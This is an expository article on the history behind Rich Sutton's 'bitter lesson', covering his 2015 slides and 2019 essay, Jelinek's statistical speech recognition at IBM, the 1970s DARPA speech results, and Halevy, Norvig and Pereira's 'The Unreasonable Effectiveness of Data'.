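# Precursors of the bitter lesson: Jelinek, Moravec, Legg and "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data"

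## What Sutton's 2019 essay claims, and his earlier slides

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit more computation have in the long run beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Rich Sutton named it in *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay he posted on his website on 13 March 2019. Others had made related claims earlier: Frederick Jelinek, who led speech recognition research at IBM; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, researchers at Google. How much of the essay they anticipated depends on exactly what Sutton argued in it and what he had argued in talks before 2019.

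Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He and Andrew Barto received the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for laying the field's foundations (ACM, 2025). His first degree was in psychology, although he tells AI researchers to stop copying how people think. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own lab, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

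### Computation, search, learning and hand-written knowledge

Computation, or compute, here means the number of arithmetic operations a program can use. It grows because hardware gets cheaper. Moore's law, named after the chip engineer Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sutton uses the term more broadly for a steady exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation. In his talks he has said that the amount of computation the same money buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in five years, a hundredfold in ten, and ten-thousandfold in twenty.

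Chess shows what a program can do with the extra operations. A programmer can write in what good players know, such as that a rook is worth about five pawns, an exposed king is a danger, and certain openings are sound. This hand-written knowledge improves the program's play immediately. The program can also search, trying each move, each possible reply, and each answer to that reply, then picking the move that leads to the best positions it can find. A typical position offers around 35 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead by brute force means examining 35⁴ positions, about 1.5 million, and looking six ahead means examining 35⁶, about 1.8 billion. Real programs search deeper with the same computation by skipping branches that cannot affect the choice, but even brute-force search improves with faster hardware alone. Searching two more half-moves takes about 1,200 times as much computation.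 If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, that increase takes about fifteen years and requires no new knowledge of chess from the programmer.

Learning is the third ingredient. A program that plays or studies many games can adjust its own numbers until they predict who wins, so nobody has to decide that a rook is worth five pawns. With more computation, the program can learn from more games and adjust more numbers.

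### The argument of the essay

Sutton begins with the falling cost of computation. He writes that most researchers have worked as if the computation available to their programs were constant. If it were, adding human knowledge would be sensible, since it would be one of the only ways to improve performance. But the assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, so researchers see the gain from added knowledge during the project but miss the gain from cheaper hardware that comes shortly afterward.

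Sutton concedes that researchers could both build in human knowledge and rely on computation, but he gives three reasons why in practice they don't. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in, and human knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that leave it less able to use more computation. The third reason must be the most important. The first two are about people, and alone they would explain why progress came late, but not why a program full of expert knowledge should stop improving when somebody runs it on a faster machine.

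The essay does not spell out how that happens, but chess suggests one way. Suppose a programmer writes rules that discard 30 of the 35 legal moves as unpromising. On a slow machine the rules help a lot, because the program can look much further along the five moves that remain. On a fast machine the same rules limit how well the program can play. If the winning move is a queen sacrifice that the rules discard, the program won't find it even with more computation.

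Sutton sums up the history in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. In the long run, the gains level off and the approach even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers see a method they dislike beat the one they favoured.

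He supports this with four cases:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is.
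- In speech recognition, by Sutton's account, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s.
- In computer vision, deep neural networks (many-layered models whose numerical settings come from training) displaced programs that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen.

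Sutton advises researchers to put their effort into methods that keep improving as computation grows, and he names two that seem to do so without limit, search and learning. He also advises them to stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because the world that minds have to deal with is endlessly complex. They should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he writes, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that he repeated at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that building in human knowledge holds AI back in the long run.

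Sutton's four cases are thin evidence. He says he chose some of the most prominent examples, and all four support his argument. He mentions no project that scaled up computation and failed, and no field in which hand-written knowledge kept its lead, so a reader can't tell from the essay how often the pattern holds. He also doesn't measure the levelling-off that his argument depends on.

The vision example also fits Sutton's argument less well than he suggests. He says that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means that a network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, on the assumption that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. That assumption is human knowledge about a symmetry in images, and Sutton includes symmetries in his list of things to leave out. The example shows that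 networks with less built-in knowledge beat programs with more, but not that a network with none would have won.

The essay has no references. Kasparov is the only person it mentions, apart from the names in "Moore's law" and "hidden Markov models". Jelinek, Moravec, Legg, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira do not appear. The word "data" does not appear either, though the passage on speech mentions "huge training sets" once. The essay alone does not show whether Sutton knew that others had made the argument before him, but his slides partly answer that question.

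### The slides of January 2015

Four years before the essay, Sutton spoke at a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, organised the conference. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk as one of four overview lectures on the morning of Saturday 3 January. Norvig and Legg both sat on the scientific organising committee, and Legg also spoke on a panel the next day. Sutton was therefore in the same professional circles as two of his precursors by then, though a shared conference is poor evidence that he had read their work.

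The evidence for Moravec is much better. Sutton split his talk *Creating Human-level AI* into "When?" and "How?", and under "When?" he showed a chart credited "figure by Hans Moravec, 1998". He called its trend, a doubling of computer power per $1,000 every 18 months, "the computational megatrend". Next to it he gave his own forecast for human-level AI, which he introduced as an educated guess: a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040, and 10% that it never comes. His view had hardly changed by July 2026, when he cited the same 18-month doubling, and 2040 as the median estimate for general AI, to a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

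The later essay's argument appears under "How?". A slide headed "We have seen this story before" lists four cases in which people thought human ideas were the key, but it turned out to be something else. In chess, the key was big, efficient search (1997). In Go, it was search based on random sampling (from 2006). In natural language processing ("~1988"), people had believed in human-written rules, but it turned out that "statistical machine learning and big data were key". In recognising objects in images, it was big data sets, many parameters and long training (from 2012).

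Sutton then told his audience that there are always two approaches. In "design", people use their intuitions about how their own intelligence works to engineer a machine that works similarly. In "meta-design", they supply only general principles and general algorithms, and "leverage computation and data to determine the rest". In his reading of AI history, design has always been more appealing in the short run and meta-design more successful in the long run. The 2019 essay makes the same argument and names it the bitter lesson. Its term "meta-methods" is left over from the earlier vocabulary.

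One of the slides also shows how hard it is to predict dates from a trend. Sutton plotted the strength of the best Go programs each year and noted that, if the trend continued, a computer would become world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, fourteen months after the talk. The trend came from programs that relied on search, while AlphaGo combined search with deep learning. On the slide, Sutton credited progress in Go to search alone; by 2019 he had added self-play.

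### Where the data went

Sutton gave the talk at least twice more between the slides and the essay, and the wording changed. In February 2016 he wrote, in the abstract in UBC Computer Science's *The Future of AI* (2016), that the longest trend in AI was the falling price of computation, "and thus a greater role for search, learning, and all things meta". For his Toronto talk that October, he changed "all things meta" to "all things scalable" in the abstract in Fields Institute's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*. The phrase "bitter lesson" came later. Sutton first presented it in public on 6 April 2018, according to a copy of his own list of talks that the Korean blogger fishpoint posted in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*.

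In the 2015 slides, the reason for success varies from case to case. It is search in the games, while data is part of the answer in language and vision, and the definition of meta-design puts computation and data side by side. From 2016 on, Sutton puts cheaper computation first, and the "thus" in the abstracts marks the rest as its consequence. By 2019, computation is the only cause he gives, and learning matters because it is a way of using computation.

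Sutton doesn't explain why data dropped out, but notes on the Toronto talk in Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017) contain a likely reason. He still listed big data sets among the keys to language and vision. But when he asked how well supervised learning scales, meaning learning from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, he replied "not so much", because people have to provide the training data. According to the same notes, a method is scalable to the extent that its performance grows in proportion to the computation it gets. Labelled examples fail that test because more computation doesn't produce more of them. On this view, a large labelled data set is partly another form of human input, so it fits awkwardly among the successes in an argument for doing without human input. The 2015 slides already listed "learning without labels" among the things the field increasingly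 wanted.

This is a reconstruction, and the essay may leave out data simply because it is only two pages long. Either way, a researcher who followed the slides would look for large collections of text and images as well as faster machines, while someone who read only the essay might conclude that such collections matter little, even though two of its four cases, speech and vision, depended on them.

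### Three questions for the precursors

The slides and the essay together suggest asking which resource each earlier writer expects to grow and what he tells researchers to stop doing. For Sutton, the growing resources were computation and data in 2015, and computation per dollar in 2019. A precursor who relies on growth in data alone has a different theory, even if he recommends the same programs. Sutton objects to any attempt to build in "how we think we think", so a complaint about hand-written grammars covers only a small part of his objection.

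The claim can be read as a forecast or as advice on method. In the slides Sutton kept the two apart, with Moravec's chart and the dates under "When?" and meta-design under "How?". In the essay he used the rising curve from the first half of the talk as the reason for the advice in the second half, and left out the dates. A forecast can fail, as the Go projection did, without making the advice wrong. Someone can also predict human-level machines by a certain year without having a view on whether researchers should write rules.

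## Jelinek's remark about linguists and the method behind it

Frederick Jelinek is best known for joking that his speech recognizer got better "every time I fire a linguist". Taken literally, this is the bitter lesson, that a program improves when the experts are removed. Jelinek ran IBM's speech recognition group from 1972 to 1993. His group replaced hand-written grammar with counts of words, but he also spent years trying to put grammar back in.

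### The wording, the date and the linguists

Nobody has settled the wording or the occasion of Jelinek's remark. In one version, he made it at an IEEE speech workshop. Another, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves", comes from a 1988 workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, on evaluating language systems, where Jelinek spoke about measuring the quality of grammars. His own reference list dates that talk to 1998, which must be a misprint, because Martha Palmer of the computer company Unisys reported on the workshop at a meeting in early 1989. Steve Young, another speech researcher, told a story in which a linguist resigned, Jelinek hired an engineer instead, the system improved, and he encouraged a second linguist to leave, with the same result.

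Jelinek discussed the quotation in a 2004 prize lecture, which he published in 2005. He had hoped for years that it was apocryphal, but he now accepted that he had said it. He added that he "never fired anyone". He described what happened to the linguists in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (automatic speech recognition and machine translation), his 2009 speech on receiving a lifetime award from the Association for Computational Linguistics. When IBM set up the group, senior managers decided that it would need linguists and lent it three from another department: Fred Damerau, Stan Petrick and Jane Robinson. They went back to that department in the 1970s, long before the 1988 workshop. Jelinek gives no error rates from before and after they left, so the joke doesn't report an experiment, and the evidence has to come from what the group built.

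### Recognition as decoding

According to Jelinek, IBM started its speech recognition research because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everybody's needs and that its business would dry up. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing cycles, and a task force recommended a research group.

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. They treated the speaker as the sender of a string of words W, and everything between the speaker's intention and the recorded sound as a noisy channel that turns W into an acoustic signal A. The recognizer receives A and has to work out the most probable W. By Bayes' rule,

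P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate W, so the recognizer can ignore it and choose the word string that maximizes P(A|W) × P(W).

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that somebody saying W would produce this signal. The group cut each recording into slices a hundredth of a second long and replaced each slice with the closest of 200 typical sounds. It then represented each word as a hidden Markov model, a chain of states, each with its own probabilities of producing each sound and of moving to the next state. The states are hidden because the recognizer observes only the sounds. Training determined the probabilities, but a pronunciation dictionary specified which speech sounds made up each word, so some phonetic knowledge remained in the system.

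The second factor, the language model, is the probability that anybody would say W in the first place. Lecture slides from Columbia University show why a recognizer needs it. "It is easy to recognize speech" sounds very like "It is easy to wreck a nice peach", but the first is far more likely to be said. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language Modelling* reports 1988 results on a task with a 997-word vocabulary. With no language model, the recognizer got 29.4% of the words wrong. Ruling out word pairs that couldn't occur cut that to 6.3%, and adding probabilities for the other pairs removed a third of the remaining errors, bringing the rate to 4.2%.

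### Trigrams and smoothing

Jelinek's group at IBM began with artificial grammars, for which it knew P(W) exactly. In about 1978 it moved on to real English and had to estimate P(W). The group assumed the answer would involve English grammar. Before he left, Petrick had told them, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never did, and the group used trigrams, sequences of three words, at the suggestion of the computer designer John Cocke.

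A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it:

P(W) ≈ P(w₁, w₂) × P(w₃|w₁, w₂) × P(w₄|w₂, w₃) × …

The obvious way to estimate P(w₃|w₁, w₂) is to count how often the three words occur in sequence in a corpus and divide by how often the first two do. But 5,000 words can form 125 billion trigrams, and most of them, including many valid ones, will not occur in any corpus the group could have collected. An unseen trigram gets probability zero. Because the model multiplies the trigram probabilities, any sentence containing an unseen trigram also gets probability zero, and the recognizer is certain to get it wrong.

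The remedy is smoothing, which gives unseen sequences some probability. The group first used linear interpolation, a weighted average of the frequencies f for three words, two words and one:

P(w₃|w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. Take the phrase "the linguist resigned", with invented numbers. Suppose that "resigned" never follows "the linguist" in the corpus, that it follows "linguist" 2% of the time, and that it makes up one word in a thousand overall. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is

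0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061

The phrase is now unlikely instead of impossible. The weights have to be estimated on text that was not used for the counts. On the original text, the trigram frequencies would always fit best and get all the weight, so unseen trigrams would again have zero probability.

Nothing in this procedure involves nouns, verbs or meaning. A bigger corpus improves it without any new ideas from the programmer. Sutton looks for the same property in a method, except that here the improvement comes from more text rather than more computation.

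### Perplexity

The group also invented perplexity, a measure of how hard a recognition task is. If H is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits, perplexity is 2 to the power H. A perplexity of 7 means the next word is about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely words.

Researchers in the DARPA speech project used a different measure, the branching factor, which is the average number of words that the grammar allows next. Jelinek called it a false measure. It can overstate how hard a task is. For example, suppose a ten-word sentence has one position where any of 100 words could occur, all equally likely, and nine positions where only one word could. The branching factor is 10.9, but the perplexity is the tenth root of 100, or about 1.6, because nine of the ten words are certain.

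He gives a perplexity of about 7 for IBM's first test grammar, which produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", and 2 for DARPA's. The comparison favours his own group, and the DARPA figure is doubtful. He attaches it to Resource Management, a grammar for questions about navy ships. That was the task behind the 1988 results above, not the task in the 1970s project. MIT OpenCourseWare gives perplexities for it of about 60 with the list of word pairs and 20 with their probabilities, though the full grammar would be more restrictive than either.

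### From dictation to translation

The group used the trigram model in Tangora, a dictation system named after a champion typist. It had a 5,000-word vocabulary, and people tested it by reading aloud sentences from IBM's internal correspondence. The group had promised management that Tangora would run in essentially real time by 1984, and it did. Users had to train the system on their own voices and pause between words, but it could take dictation in ordinary office English, whereas the DARPA systems of the 1970s handled questions in a narrow artificial language.

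In 1987 the group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program searches for the English sentence E that maximizes P(F|E) × P(E), as if the speaker had thought of an English sentence and a noisy channel had turned it into French. The training data came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. None of the researchers spoke French when they started, and several took a two-week course.

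### The case against counting words

In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a letter attacking speech recognition research. He compared its appeal with that of turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer and going to the moon. He argued that people follow speech because they know the language and have some idea of what the speaker is likely to say, so a machine without such knowledge would manage only small, artificial tasks. The first half of this argument has held up well. A language model estimates what a speaker is likely to say, and in the 1988 results a recognizer did badly without one. Pierce was wrong to assume that only something like real understanding could supply that estimate.

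Jelinek had sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures at MIT and for a time wanted to switch to linguistics. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky made the mathematical objection that no finite-state model, meaning one with a fixed number of possible memory states, can describe English, because words that depend on each other can be any distance apart. In "The reports that the linguist wrote last year were wrong", the verb is "were" because of "reports", but a trigram model predicts it from "last year". A model that remembers more words still fails on longer sentences, since a speaker can always insert another clause.

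In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Xuedong Huang, James Baker and Reddy reply that a Markov model of language is an approximation and doesn't assume that language really works that way. Baker is defending his own early work, but the reply is sound. Chomsky's argument proves that such a model must fail on some sentences, but not how often those sentences occur in office mail.

In 1988, the IBM group submitted its first translation results to Coling, a computational linguistics conference. An anonymous reviewer wrote that the statistical approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The review is a clear example of the attitude Sutton criticizes. Jelinek presented it as a rejection, but that year's proceedings include the group's paper "A statistical approach to language translation", so the reviewer's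 opinion evidently did not keep the work out.

The reviewer was at least right that the idea was old. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), Kenneth Church describes the field as swinging every couple of decades between empiricism, which relies on data, and rationalism, which relies on theory. He places empiricism in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s, and wonders whether rationalism will return in the 2010s. Researchers instead turned to neural networks trained on far more data, which fits Sutton's one-way history better. The earlier swings are still a problem for that history, because the field had statistical methods in the 1950s and gave them up for about twenty years.

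### Jelinek's attempts to bring grammar back

Jelinek did not think trigrams were good. In *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman recalled that Jelinek's favourite adjective for them was "moronic". Liberman took the word as a challenge, to himself and others, to do better. Jelinek believed that linguistic intuition should determine the structure of a model and data should determine the numbers in it. Using linguistic intuition to choose the structure is very close to what Sutton tells researchers to avoid.

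His group tried several times to act on it. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words didn't help. Decision trees, which use a series of questions to sort contexts into groups, did improve predictions, but the group decided the gain was not worth the complication. Looking back in 2009, Jelinek added that the gain was worth even less now that the internet supplied so much text.

The most expensive attempt began in 1987. The researchers were "sure" that a grammatical model would beat trigrams. To learn the grammar from examples, they paid the University of Lancaster to produce a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand. Jelinek wanted quantity more than quality, and he preferred intelligent native speakers to linguists as annotators because he expected their mistakes to cancel out. Local housewives did the marking, led by a high-school dropout.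 The treebank still relied on human knowledge, and it is the kind of labelled data that Sutton later said doesn't scale.

Grammar did eventually help a little. In 2000 Jelinek and Ciprian Chelba published a language model that built up the structure of a sentence word by word, and it gave lower perplexity and fewer recognition errors than a trigram model. By then Jelinek had been trying to use grammar for more than twenty years. His experience supports Sutton's observation that researchers keep returning to human knowledge for small gains, but it is poor support for the slogan, because he kept working on grammar himself after he had supposedly fired the linguists.

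### Who won the DARPA speech project

The competition in Sutton's speech example is the DARPA project of 1971–76. Sutton credits the win to hidden Markov models and much more computation. Jelinek similarly considers Dragon "clearly the best" of the systems. James Baker and his wife Janet built it at Carnegie Mellon University with hidden Markov models. Jelinek ranks Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, second. He was not a neutral judge, because IBM, where Jelinek worked, attended the project's meetings without competing and soon hired both Bakers.

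The published results put Harpy first. DARPA had asked for a system that could handle connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reprint the figures for the final systems of 1976:

| System | Built at | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech | Branching factor |
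|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 9% and 26% (two grammars) | 85 | 33 and 46 |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC | System Development Corporation | 76% | 92 | 105 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. The results in the lower half of the table reveal little about the methods, because HWIM and SDC used much less restrictive grammars and were not tuned to individual speakers. Harpy and Hearsay-II are easier to compare because they ran on the same task with the same test data, although Hearsay-II's result comes from only 22 sentences spoken by one man.

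Dragon is missing because it was an earlier system, first demonstrated in April 1974. Its rival was Hearsay-I, which combined separate modules of knowledge about sounds, grammar and meaning. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, by Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong on average and Hearsay-I 69%. Dragon was also five to ten times slower, because it searched every possible path through its network. This comparison closely matches Sutton's description, because a statistical method did far more computation and beat a knowledge-based one. But it took place inside one university, two years before the final evaluation, and Dragon still got about half the sentences wrong, too many to count as a success.

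Harpy came out of an attempt to find out which features of Dragon and Hearsay-I mattered. Its builders put in a lot of knowledge by hand: a grammar for the task, a graph of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program then took 13 hours of computing time to compile this into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Harpy recognized a sentence using beam search, moving through the network from left to right, following many paths at once and dropping any whose score fell too far behind the best. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

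Harpy took Dragon's single network, and with it the practice of delaying decisions until it had processed more of the sentence. Bruce Lowerre explains in the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), that Harpy left out Dragon's transition probabilities. It still learned some things from data, since semi-automatic methods helped to produce its pronunciations and sound templates. Huang, Baker and Reddy later grouped Harpy with Dragon as systems built on hidden Markov processes. The grouping fits the shape of the network, but Harpy, the winner, lacked part of what made Dragon statistical.

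Why Harpy beat Hearsay-II is less certain. Erman and colleagues, who built the losing system, suggest three reasons. Harpy's search needed so little computation that it could keep more possibilities open and was less likely to discard the right one. Its rules for word boundaries were better, and its builders had tested and tuned it more. Sutton could cite the first reason as support, but the second is that Harpy had better hand-written knowledge. Harpy also won with a third of Hearsay-II's computation. Reddy concluded that the project was one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate, which is almost the opposite of Sutton's lesson.

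So Sutton's account of the example is wrong. The 1976 winner combined search with hand-written knowledge, and hidden Markov models took over the field afterwards. Sutton and Jelinek both seem to have mistaken that later success for the result of the competition.

The years after 1976 support Sutton's argument better. Erman and colleagues expected Harpy's design to struggle with richer tasks that needed more kinds of knowledge, and they expected systems that combined many kinds to become more common. They mentioned in passing that falling computer costs would make larger networks practical. In 1987 researchers at Carnegie Mellon built Sphinx, which recognized speech from people it had never heard, chiefly because they trained its hidden Markov models on speech from many more people. Its successor was the most accurate system in DARPA's 1992 evaluation. Huang, Baker and Reddy come closer to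 Sutton's 2015 slides than to his essay when they call statistical learning, supported by computing power and massive training data, the most significant driving force in the field's progress.

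## Halevy, Norvig and Pereira on data against elaborate models

By 2009 most researchers in language processing had accepted Jelinek's approach, including some who had once dismissed it. After Jelinek died, Chelba (2010) collected the recollections of colleagues at Google in *Remembering Fred Jelinek*. Bob Moore first heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure that his approach "could not possibly be useful". Fernando Pereira met him at a DARPA workshop on making language research more empirical and was "not fully convinced by Fred's vision", although he had begun to explore similar ideas. Jelinek later doubted Pereira about a new way of representing speech recognizers, but was persuaded once experiments had shown that it worked.

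Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (March 2009) that researchers with enough data can do without most elaborate models. Jelinek never went that far and spent decades trying to improve on trigrams with grammar, whereas they thought a larger corpus would usually help more. Their conclusion resembles Sutton's, but the resource they expect to grow is data, much of it human writing, and Sutton now thinks that learning from human writing limits what machines can achieve.

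### Why speech and translation came first

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" adapts the title of a 1960 essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner, who asked why mathematics is unreasonably effective in the natural sciences. Much of physics fits into formulas as short as f = ma, but one informal grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. Halevy and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were an elegant theory, accept that language is complicated, and rely on data.

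Halevy, Norvig and Pereira then explain why speech recognition and translation had succeeded before tasks that look easier, such as sorting documents by topic. People translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, so large collections of matched inputs and outputs already exist. Nobody routinely marks the grammatical structure of sentences, so researchers have to pay experts to do it, and the experts work slowly and disagree with each other. Jelinek's group at IBM had used both kinds of data. The Canadian parliament's bilingual proceedings already existed, but IBM had to pay for the treebank.

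With enough examples, memorizing becomes a good policy. The translation systems of 2009 consisted mostly of huge tables of phrases and their translations, and their builders added general rules only where the rules beat memorizing, as with dates and numbers. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira claim that, invariably, "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" with less data. They also think that for many tasks, a billion or so examples cover nearly all the distinctions people care about.

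Halevy, Norvig and Pereira want to keep rare events, which statisticians often discard as noise. If a million phrases each turn up once in a billion words, together they account for one phrase in a thousand, and a program that drops them all will keep meeting phrases it has no data on.

### A trillion words and a million photographs

One of the authors remembers the excitement, as an undergraduate, of using the Brown Corpus, a million words of English with hand-corrected part-of-speech labels. In 2006 Google released counts from a trillion words of web pages. The text had spelling mistakes, broken sentences and no labels, but Halevy, Norvig and Pereira think that having a million times as much of it outweighs these drawbacks.

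Halevy, Norvig and Pereira describe Google's release as covering all sequences of up to five words. But Google had left out the rare ones, as Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) point out, so the trio's main example broke their own rule. Buck and his co-authors kept the rare sequences in their own collection, built from 975 billion words and punctuation marks. Large language models built from it improved translation by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. This modest gain doesn't show how much the rare sequences contributed.

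The other prominent example is filling a hole in a photograph convincingly, for instance after removing a parked car. In *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, Hays and Efros search a large collection for similar scenes, cut a fitting patch from each of the best matches, blend it in, and offer the user 20 results to choose from. Their first trials of the matching, with ten thousand photographs, were "very discouraging". With a million, the same method made what they call a qualitative leap, and they eventually collected 2.3 million. LIACS's *Scene Completion*, which describes a reimplementation at Leiden University, reports the same difference between ten thousand images and several million.

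Hays and Efros also asked twenty people to judge whether pictures were real photographs. The pictures were a mixture of untouched photographs, the new completions, and completions by an older method that reuses texture from the same picture. Participants judged 37% of the new completions to be real, compared with 10% of the older ones and 87% of the untouched photographs. The older method did better on plain textured backgrounds, and the new one often failed on unusual scenes.

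The example is less purely about data than the 2009 essay suggests. To find similar scenes, the program summarizes each photograph by the strength of its edges in six orientations and at five scales, a description that people designed. Sutton says deep networks later displaced this kind of hand-chosen feature. Hays and Efros call the scene matching the most important element of their method, so the program that improved with more data already contained some human knowledge.

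### Two studies of corpus size

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" cites nothing for its claim about simple models, but two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill, had measured something close to it in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). They wanted to improve a grammar checker, and before designing a new algorithm, they tried giving existing ones far more text. The algorithms had to use the surrounding words to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right choice, so nobody had to label examples by hand.

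Banko and Brill trained four learning algorithms on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and tested them on separate text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, up to a billion words. Letting several algorithms vote, a standard way to get more out of a small corpus, helped at first but made the results worse on the largest corpora. They suggested that researchers spend less effort comparing algorithms on small corpora and more on building large annotated ones.

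They also tested what happens when only some of the text has correct labels. They trained ten classifiers on a million words, had them label further text, and kept for training only the cases on which all ten agreed. For "then" and "than", accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. With correct labels for the whole billion words, it reached 98.8%. The program therefore needed correct labels as well as more text, and it could get them without extra labeling only because human writers had already supplied them.

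All four algorithms were fairly simple, so the study doesn't really pit simple models against elaborate ones. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, come closer to doing that. The title is misleading today, because their models were tables of up to 300 billion n-grams, counted from up to two trillion words and punctuation marks. The best smoothing method of the time, Kneser-Ney, takes into account how many different words a word follows. "Francisco" is common, for instance, but nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess anywhere else. Brants and his co-authors tried a much cruder method, which they named Stupid Backoff. For trigrams it works like this:

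S(w₃|w₁, w₂) = f(w₃|w₁, w₂) if the trigram occurs in the corpus, and 0.4 × S(w₃|w₂) if it doesn't

In the earlier example, "resigned" never follows "the linguist" but follows "linguist" 2% of the time, so its score is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. These scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities, but a translation program only has to rank its candidates. Brants and colleagues found that the crude method took little computation to train and that its quality approached Kneser-Ney's as the corpus grew.

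The crude method came close to the careful one in quality but didn't beat it. Its advantage was that it could run on text for which the careful method needed too much computation, and that advantage didn't last. By 2014 Buck and colleagues were applying Kneser-Ney smoothing to nearly a trillion words. So "simple beats elaborate" was partly a claim about which method made better use of the available machines, which is close to Sutton's view. Halevy and colleagues touch on this when they note that the time needed to count words grows only in proportion to the data and that many computers can share the work. They write almost nothing else about hardware, and Sutton writes almost nothing about data in his essay.

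### The Semantic Web and the cost of annotation

In 2009 the best-known alternative to mining raw text was the Semantic Web. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and others proposed that people publish data in standard formal vocabularies, called ontologies, so that programs could exchange it without having to interpret prose. Halevy and colleagues thought this would work in places but not for most of the web. Small sites lack the skills, competitors won't agree on a vocabulary, some people lie, and rare concepts cost too much to formalize. For the cost they cite Project Halo, which encoded a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason with it, at $10,000 a page. For the trillion pages then on the web, the bill would be

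$10⁴ per page × 10¹² pages = $10¹⁶

That is ten quadrillion dollars, more than 150 years of the world's economic output at the time. Encoding the web as thoroughly as a chemistry textbook was therefore unaffordable, but the Semantic Web didn't require that. Marking an address as an address is far cheaper. At one cent a page, the total would be $10 billion, spread over millions of site owners.

Defenders of the Semantic Web replied within days. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira had argued that no ontology could settle which business the name "Joe's Pizza" refers to, since hundreds have that name. Mirek Sopek, commenting on a blog post called *The unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009), answered that this misses the point, because the Semantic Web needs to record only that "Joe's Pizza" is a company name. He was right about the proposal's modest aim, but his answer does not solve the problem they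 had raised, which is that somebody still has to work out which Joe's Pizza is meant.

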